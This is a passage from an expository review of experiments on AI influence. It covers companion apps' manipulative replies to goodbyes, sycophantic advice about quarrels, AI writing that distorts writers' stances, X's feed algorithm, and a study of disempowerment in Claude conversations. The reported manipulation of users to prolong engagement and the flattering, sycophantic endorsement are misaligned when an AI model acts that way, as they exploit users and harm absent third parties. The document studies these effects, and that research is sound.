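A summary with no false statements can still change the tone of the original by leaving things out. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer praised a tablet's price, looks, weight, speed and apps but decided to return it, mainly because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary included most of the complaints but only the praise for the apps and customisation. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

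The news assistant could do the same with an article about the new homes. If the operator's log contains only the article's title or topic, a full summary and one that omits every objection will look the same in the log. A model with access to the summaries could tell them apart, and with the original article as well, it could check what the assistant had left out.

### When information matters more than style

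The largest experiments on AI persuasion support giving content a central place in models of preference change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured how far people agreed with a political position after talking to a model.

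Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point, on average, to the shift in opinion. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. The density of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions. Between 36% and 42% of the initial shift remained after a month, longer than the other experiments could show effects lasting. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

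This is strong evidence that style is not the main route of influence. The most important factor in these experiments was information, which is content, so a model that recorded every claim an assistant made would include it. Leaving out personal tailoring would make little difference to the model.

However, the published recommender models don't record content in that much detail. A vector that describes an article about housing doesn't show whether the assistant made two claims about it or twenty. To use the finding, a designer would need to analyse the assistant's own text, as Moore and colleagues' belief model does by splitting messages into claims.

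The experiments also compared whole strategies of persuasion. A model that makes moral appeals may offer fewer facts, so the poor result for moral reframing does not show how two messages with the same facts but different moral terms would compare. Wise and colleagues came closer to that comparison and found an effect. The setting may also matter, because someone debating a chatbot expects arguments and can prepare to resist them, while someone accepting a suggested sentence ending may not realise that the assistant is arguing for anything.

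### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps reply when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, or 1,200 in total.

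In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, which lowers the rate across all six to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The audit did not determine where these replies come from. Developers may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them in training.

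De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The program replied with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing either one of the same manipulative replies or a plainer farewell, and rated their intention to stop using such an app.

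| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Promise of "one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complaint about leaving so early | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

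People stayed about six times as long after a promise of "one more thing" as after an ordinary farewell, a difference of about 82 seconds. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is larger because hardly anyone continued after an ordinary farewell.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise raised ratings of curiosity from about 51 to 68 but left ratings of how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57 out of 100, so expected enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In about three-quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were simply being polite.

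Methods that infer preferences from behaviour, such as Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method, could wrongly treat the extra messages as evidence that the user had come to like the companion more, when the user was trying to say goodbye.

The final column of the table shows that people who read the needy or coercive replies were much more inclined to leave the app for good, so a system trained on long-term use might learn to avoid those replies, which users resent most. The promise of "one more thing" did not make people more inclined to leave, although they still rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. Training on long-term use might therefore preserve that reply, which holds users longest.

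The same words can have a different effect when a user is leaving, because the user has to delay their departure to respond. In the middle of a conversation, "I want to say one more thing" requires nothing extra of the user, who was going to read the next message anyway. After a goodbye, they have to stay to find out what it is. Politeness adds to the pressure, because people usually wait for the other person to finish before they walk away. A goodbye also signals that the user is about to leave, so an extra message is more valuable to the system then than a minute earlier. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye, and the share was over half among the most engaged users.

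This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The researchers varied the wording of the reply, but everyone received it immediately after saying goodbye. To isolate timing, they would have to send the same promise to some people mid-conversation and to others as they left. Dezfouli and colleagues' reward-scheduling game provides better evidence that timing alone can steer people, because the system could not change the number of rewards on offer.

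### Emotional state and emotional style

In a one-week experiment in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive or negative words from the feeds of 689,003 users, without asking for their specific consent. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand (d = 0.02). When they saw fewer negative posts, their share of negative words fell by 0.07 points.

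These effects are about a tenth the size of those in the autocomplete experiment. Kramer and colleagues argued that even small effects matter on a network with so many users, which is true of the total number of posts affected. But an effect this small would be nearly useless for predicting one person's preferences. The study is also weak evidence about the emotional channel, because Facebook changed which posts people saw and measured the words they used, and users may have echoed their friends' vocabulary without feeling any different.

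A chatbot might have more effect on people because its tone responds to them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used them heavily, especially with the neutral voice. A single number for the effect of an expressive voice would therefore be misleading.

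In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. In trials with 3,532 people, the model's appeal and people's attachment to it peaked when relationship-seeking was moderate. This supports the earlier doubt about whether a neglected variable always goes to an extreme, though moderate warmth could still influence users.

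Both trials provide more evidence about people's feelings towards a chatbot than about changes in their other preferences. They also varied the chatbot's style, whereas the variable missing from a preference-dynamics model may be the user's mood. Researchers could test this by measuring people's anxiety, randomly assigning them a calm or an alarming summary of the same facts, and checking whether anxious readers' preferences changed more, but none of these experiments did so.

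Tone is hard to vary without changing content. The earlier experiment on warmth found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, and a more expressive chatbot may also talk about different things. To isolate tone, researchers would need to check the facts in both versions.

### How large the missing part is

The experiments measured such different things that their effect sizes can't be averaged. The table shows how well each experiment held information constant and what its result is evidence about.

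| Experiment | Did people receive the same information? | Size of effect | Outcome and when researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Yes | 50 percentage points | One hypothetical choice, immediately |
| Wise and colleagues | Mostly | Significant change in budgets | One policy choice, during the task |
| Jakesch and colleagues | No | d of about 0.2 | Opinion, minutes later |
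| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Mostly, for the static-text comparison | Larger shift with autocomplete | Opinion, after the task |
| Alessa and colleagues | No | 32 percentage points | Stated purchases, immediately |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on personalisation | No | Less than 1 percentage point | Opinion, immediately |
| De Freitas and colleagues | No | Up to 82 extra seconds | Time spent, within ten minutes |
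| Kramer and colleagues | No | d of 0.02 | Words used, over one week |

In Jakesch and colleagues' autocomplete experiment, the total effect on opinions was about 0.2 standard deviations. If the arguments and their delivery both pushed people towards the assistant's view, delivery alone contributed less than that. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' comparison of autocomplete with static text suggests that delivery did contribute something. This is a modest effect for one writing session. Daily use could have a larger one, but the effects of separate sessions might also fade or cancel out, and these experiments can't show which.

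The static-text result implies that a content-only model fitted to data from people reading articles will underestimate the effect of the same arguments when an assistant offers them as endings to sentences people are writing.

The four-option example in the theory also required a single form of delivery to both earn the system more reward and change what the user wants. The goodbye experiments show that a few words can increase engagement, but they did not measure whether preferences changed beyond the conversation. The autocomplete experiments show that delivery can affect opinions, but they did not test whether the more influential version would earn higher ratings or more use. An experiment that measured both outcomes for the same messages would show how often they occur together.

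## Experiments on effects that reach other people or continue off the platform

The autocomplete and goodbye experiments measured only the person using the assistant, and only for about an hour. That person may later argue with neighbours, write to the council, or make up with a friend. To measure effects on other people or on later behaviour, researchers have to find people who never used the system, or ask users weeks later what they did.

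### Why an A/B test misses spillover

Suppose someone who reads the news assistant's summaries repeats "another field lost" at dinner, and a sister turns against the new homes. If the sister has never used the assistant, the operator has no record of her. If she does use it, her record shows a growing interest in protests after weeks of neutral summaries. A model fitted to one user at a time includes only her own articles and picks, so it attributes the change to noise or to something she happened to read. A manipulation penalty based on that model adds up the predicted changes user by user, so the penalty for influencing someone who talks to many people is no larger than for influencing someone who talks to almost no one.

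Companies usually measure the effect of a new feature with an *A/B test*, in which they give the feature to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. The comparison assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption *interference*.

In an invented example, a user who receives pressing summaries shifts 4 points against the new homes. Users also shift by up to 3 points because of what their contacts tell them. Let z be 1 for a user who gets pressing summaries and 0 for one who gets neutral summaries, and let m be the share of the user's contacts who get pressing ones:

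$$\text{shift} = 4z + 3m$$

Random assignment gives both groups the same m on average.

| Share of users who get pressing summaries | Average shift in that group | Average shift in the comparison group | Difference in the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4 |

When everyone gets pressing summaries, the average user shifts by 7, but the test gives 4 at every stage of the launch. Spillover raises the averages of both test groups equally, so it cancels out of the difference. The test can also overestimate the effect. If people react against what their neighbours tell them, so that spillover at full launch is −3 instead of 3, the test still gives 4 but a full launch shifts users by only 1.

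A penalty that uses the comparison group as its baseline also understates the shift. When half the users get pressing summaries, they end up 5.5 points from where they would have been if nobody had received any, but only 4 points from the comparison group, because that group has moved too.

The operator could recover most of the missing effect by assigning whole towns to one version or the other. If a fifth of each person's contacts live in other towns and half of the towns get pressing summaries, the two sets of towns differ by 6.4. But this leaves perhaps a hundred towns to compare instead of a hundred thousand users, so chance differences between towns matter more. It also requires knowing roughly who talks to whom, and it leaves out residents who don't use the assistant unless someone surveys them.

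### What AI-assisted writing does to its readers

An assistant that helps people write can also affect their readers. Jakesch and colleagues found that autocomplete can shift the writer's own opinions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied the effects on readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Across three of their five studies, 2,939 British adults wrote political opinions with and without AI, and separate groups of readers judged the results.

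In the main study, each of 1,501 writers rated their agreement with three political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

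The 10,017 readers did not know that AI was involved. AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, and made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. It also made the writers seem less angry, more optimistic, better educated and richer. These effects were smaller but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph to rewrite.

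Most of these exchanges would look like good service in the operator's log, because the writer asked for a paragraph and accepted it unchanged. The writer's own views may not have changed at all, and then even a perfect model of the writer's preference dynamics would predict no change.

AI writing affected readers' behaviour and opinions. In one follow-up, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They entrusted 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph. In another, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it, and the AI paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the human ones did. This shift was small and was measured immediately after reading, though a single published paragraph can have many readers.

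The advantage was greatest where AI had most changed how the writer came across, at 2.49p of extra trust and 2.87 points of extra persuasion. Where AI had changed little, the trust advantage was 0.58p and there was no detectable persuasive advantage. The comparison does not establish Röttger and colleagues' conclusion that the distortion itself produces these effects, because they sorted existing paragraphs by the distortion readers perceived instead of varying distortion at random. AI changed impressions most where the writer's own text was weak, so some of the larger advantage may come from comparison with weaker human paragraphs. Readers may also have responded to better information, which was the main driver of persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments.

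Before these two follow-ups, the researchers had tried to reduce the effect that made writers seem more extreme, which writers particularly disliked. In a study of 669 writers, warning some of them about distortion did not measurably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. When the model was instructed to preserve the writer's stance, the effect fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, but this difference could be due to chance.

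A third method used the readers' ratings to train two reward models. One predicted the stance readers would perceive in an AI paragraph. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the stance readers would perceive in the writer's own paragraph. The assistant generated several candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted stance was closest to the stance predicted for the writer's own paragraph. This reduced the effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

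But writers preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find that writer confident and clear, so choosing less extreme paragraphs removed about 27% of the gain in both qualities. A developer who later trained the assistant on writers' approval would therefore reward it for bringing back some of the distortion. The method also depended on ratings from thousands of readers, whom an operator does not normally survey.

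### Advice about a quarrel

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, the other party has no chance to reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong, then read one reply about the dilemma. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The replies either endorsed or disapproved of the person's actions.

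| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with warm or neutral replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare endorsing replies with disapproving ones. Repair meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, people who received endorsing replies were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs on a seven-point scale, and 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions.

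Here the same replies both pleased users and changed what they intended to do, a combination that the goodbye and autocomplete experiments did not test. Training on ratings or return visits would favour the endorsing replies. The change in intentions came from what the replies endorsed. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as human made a significant difference to people's willingness to repair the relationship. A preference-dynamics model that recorded the substance of the advice could therefore include the effect on the user, but it would still have no variable for the friend who was owed an apology.

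Cheng and colleagues did not contact those friends either, so the evidence for spillover is indirect. Their closest evidence comes from the messages that participants wrote to the other person. Among people who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsing ones. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore exist because endorsement made people less willing to apologise, because disapproval made them more willing, or both.

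Some reports of this work give different figures because they rely on the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title but only two experiments and 1,604 participants. The journal version added the experiment on human and AI labels. The live-chat results are the same in both.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a larger set of decisions. Schwardmann tested AI advice on 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision, including moral ones. The model flattered people and offered more considerations on the side they already favoured, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this shift, which matches the direction of Cheng and colleagues' result, but the information in the advice generally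 mattered more than the flattery.

Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophancy, but Schwardmann's did not. People may want approval more when they discuss their own quarrels than when they make other kinds of decision. The comparisons also differ, since Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Schwardmann measured the overall effect of advice from a typically sycophantic model. Together, the results suggest that sycophancy makes advice worse for absent third parties, but not that consulting an assistant leaves people less willing to apologise than consulting nobody would.

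### Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

Systems can also change which people a user hears from. On the social network X, this may explain why an algorithm's influence persisted after users switched it off.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active X users in the United States, without X's involvement, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned each person to X's chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. The chronological feed listed posts from accounts the user followed, and the algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

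Of the 4,965 participants, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and 580 of these switched the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and 1,841 of these switched it off. The researchers compared each group that switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
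|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Index of all attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Higher scores on the attitude measures are more conservative. All the effects of switching on except the last were statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching off were. The shift of 0.12 in the overall index is just over half the size of the autocomplete assistant's effect on opinions. On single questions, switching on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The shift seemed to come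 from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists, far fewer from news organisations, and a somewhat larger share of conservative posts. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts.

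The researchers checked this by comparing only chronological feeds. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in that feed than those who had not. The algorithm had therefore changed the chronological feed too, although that feed was meant to work without it.

A model whose only input is the displayed posts could learn that conservative posts shift opinions. But it would have no variable for the list of accounts a user follows, through which a post shown in July affects what the user sees in September. If the designer simulated switching the algorithm off, the model would predict that the posts and their influence return to what they were before it was switched on. The designer might also use the chronological feed as the baseline, assuming it shows what the user would have seen without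 the algorithm. For long-standing users, that feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, so the penalty would be too small. The penalty would be nearly zero if the designer measured influence by switching the algorithm off.

X already stores which accounts each person follows, so a designer there could easily add this variable. The researchers had to ask people for their views on Ukraine, because following an activist is only indirect evidence of those views.

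The mechanism could explain an earlier null result. Gauthier and colleagues recount that academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. That experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Another possible explanation is that Facebook and Instagram influenced people less than X did.

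The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the experiment switched the algorithm on for one group of people and off for another. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. Switching the algorithm on for a random group and later off for half of that group would test persistence more directly.

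Outside researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the experiment but had reservations about how far it applies. It covered only people who already used X regularly, on one platform and in one country, during a politically charged period. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that nobody knows whether the effect fades or grows over longer periods. Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University in Rome, attributed the shift to the amplification of engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative, rather than to direct ideological persuasion. The same kind of algorithm could push people in another direction elsewhere.

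Interference also limits the result. The experiment had a few thousand participants on a platform with tens of millions of American users, so it measures what happens when one person changes feeds and nearly everyone else keeps theirs. It does not measure any effect the algorithm has on public debate as a whole. Belén Laspra, of the University of Oviedo, pointed out that journalists and politicians use X heavily, which can bring its content to people who have never opened it.

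### Following advice after the conversation

An AI assistant's operator can read the advice the assistant gives but usually doesn't know whether anyone follows it. Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked people whether they had. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned for a survey two to three weeks later.

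Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice.

The advice did not make participants measurably happier than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the hobby group, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. In both groups, people who said they had followed advice improved more than those who had not. That difference could reflect a general readiness to make changes or a wish to give the researchers good news.

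The main weakness is that the researchers relied on people's own accounts of what they had done. Some may have misremembered, or felt they ought to say they had tried. Given the high figure in the hobby group, 75.6% should be treated with caution as a measure of AI's power over people's lives. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. The researchers also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful advice, so the results may be more reassuring than they would be for an ordinary assistant.

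People can also follow advice without wanting anything new. Someone who takes up running after a chatbot suggests it may have wanted to get fit all along. To detect a change in preferences, the researchers would have had to ask what people wanted before the conversation and again at the follow-up. Still, the operator's log of a conversation that ended politely after 20 minutes doesn't show whether the user then forgot it or left a partner.

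Luettgau and colleagues looked for features of the transcripts that predicted who would follow the advice. An overall sycophancy score did not, but in an exploratory analysis people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more. The researchers did not randomise flattery, and users who invite it may also be more inclined to take advice. Still, the wording of transcripts might help predict behaviour off the platform, if researchers collect the follow-up answers needed to estimate the relationship.

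### Deactivating an account

A platform's data doesn't show what people do instead after they leave. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Gauthier and colleagues note that participants' political polarisation also fell. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as the algorithm's suggestions, which may be why it had a political effect when switching off an algorithm did not.

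These results concern how people spend time and whom they see, both of which can shape what they want. A preference-dynamics model fitted to Facebook's logs would have no data on either. It might predict that a user would tire of a certain kind of post, but not that the user would have dinner with friends instead of scrolling.

Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two experiments before the 2020 election that measured people's emotional state. The experiments recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the control group for one, so that the act of deactivating would not itself explain the difference. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved slightly, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

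Deactivation changes every channel at once, so it can test a model's forecast of the total effect but can't show how much came from content, timing or habit. It is also an imperfect baseline. People who leave Facebook keep the opinions and friendships they formed there, just as X's users kept following accounts that its algorithm had led them to. Most friends of people who leave are still on Facebook and can tell them in person what they read there.

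## What conversation logs and longer trials show about reliance

Reliance takes weeks or months to build up, and it then changes the effect of every later message, whatever its content or wording.

Suppose that someone's opinion of the new homes settles at the average slant of everything they read about them. The assistant's summaries lean against the homes by a points, the person's other sources are neutral, and the assistant supplies a share r of their reading. Their opinion then shifts against the homes by

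$$\text{shift} = r \times a$$

If the assistant's summaries are slanted by 10 points, a user who gets a fifth of their news from it shifts by 2 points. If the same user drops the local paper and gets nine-tenths of their news from the assistant, the shift is 9 points, although the summaries are no more slanted than before. Each extra point of slant, whether from the choice of article or from its wording, now moves the user by 0.9 points instead of 0.2, but a model fitted in the early months would still use 0.2.

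Interviews with users of companion chatbots show how such a habit can form. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a man who talked several times with a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, then came to rely on it for further guidance. The evidence that trust increases later influence is thinner. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38–44% of participants switched a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, and those who trusted its competence more were more likely to follow it. But the experiment compared more trusting people with less trusting ones and did not track how anyone's trust changed over time.

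### How a dependent user looks in the logs

The user might open eight of every ten summaries in both January and December. In January, they also read the local paper and open whatever summaries interest them. By December, the summaries are their only local news. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method infers preferences from picks, so it would infer the same preferences in both months, and the predicted change and manipulation penalty would both be zero.

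The inference might be right about the user's interest in housing. But the model wrongly treats steady approval as a sign that nothing important has changed, when the user has lost the other sources that limited the assistant's influence. A satisfied user who still reads a newspaper would produce the same log, so more data of this kind would not help distinguish the two users. They would differ if the assistant went offline for two weeks or began to give bad advice.

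*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. It also cites work in which hidden emotional and behavioural states produce the observed reliance.

### One and a half million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, ran the first large study of whether everyday conversations with an assistant could distort people's beliefs, judgements or actions. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the transcripts, and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries of groups of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then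 rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

The ratings covered three kinds of *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their values. A conversation has reality distortion potential when, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. It has value judgement distortion potential when the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person. It has action distortion potential when the user leaves the assistant decisions or actions that depend on the user's values, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

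| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates correspond to about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, 720 with signs that reality distortion happened and 270 with signs of distorted action. The researchers also looked for such signs in conversations with moderate potential, so the last column isn't a subset of the one before it. The signs included users acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, or sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some users who regretted a message said "it wasn't me".

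Severe cases are rare, but moderate or severe potential was much more common in some subjects than in others. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Reliance was moderate if users had difficulty functioning without the assistant and severe if they could not function without it. In a sample of 3,850 conversations with at least moderate reliance, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people. Most had some support but used Claude to fill the gaps.

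Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more severe reliance, and the same was broadly true of attachment. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs that harm had occurred were also more common when either factor was more severe. Attachment and treating Claude as an authority had the strongest associations with these signs.

We would expect this pattern if reliance strengthens influence, but the ratings may exaggerate the pattern because the same language model judged both reliance and distortion from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. For example, someone who asks Claude what to do before every decision will tend to score high on both reliance and action distortion.

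### Users approved of many of the risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average in conversations with signs that reality distortion had happened, perhaps because people seldom know they have acquired a false belief. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of distorted judgements or actions, but those signs often included expressions of regret.

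So a designer who used thumbs-ups to estimate preferences would count many of these conversations as successes. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics does not explain all of the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude or to rate such conversations.

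The researchers then tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best. Choosing from more candidates barely changed how disempowering the selected replies were. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and this apparently offset the bias in raw approval without reversing it. If users already receive disempowering replies, training that neither encourages nor discourages such replies will not remove them.

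### What single transcripts cannot show

Reliance is a pattern across many conversations, but Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time. Someone who asks Claude one small question before each of 300 decisions, each time in a new chat, might be rated "none" every time. The study is better at finding people who say they depend on Claude than people who depend on it without saying so.

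The logs probably also undercount harm. If a user takes Claude's advice, regrets it and never returns, the log won't show the regret. No value judgement distortion was detected in the December sample, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone whose values have shifted may never notice, and so leave no sign of it in the log.

The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that Claude caused the beliefs and actions it recorded. Users often arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Some would have acted on it without Claude, and others might have got encouragement from a friend instead.

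The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Opus's ratings in a validation set were within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating. The rates apply to Claude, and other assistants may have different users and behave differently.

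### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Randomised trials can test causation, but so far they have lasted only a few weeks. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They tested text and voice versions, each with personal, non-personal and freely chosen topics. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. Those who completed it averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

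People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Of these outcomes, emotional dependence was most strongly related to time spent. But the researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, so those whose month was going badly may have turned to it more.

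The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. At equal levels of use, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. A monitor that checks only for emotional conversations could therefore miss people who depend on a chatbot for practical advice.

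The lower dependence with voice than with text also comes from comparing people at equal levels of use. But the voices themselves increased use, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Adjusting for time therefore excludes any dependence that a voice creates by keeping people talking. An operator choosing between voices would need to know the total effect, including that of the extra time.

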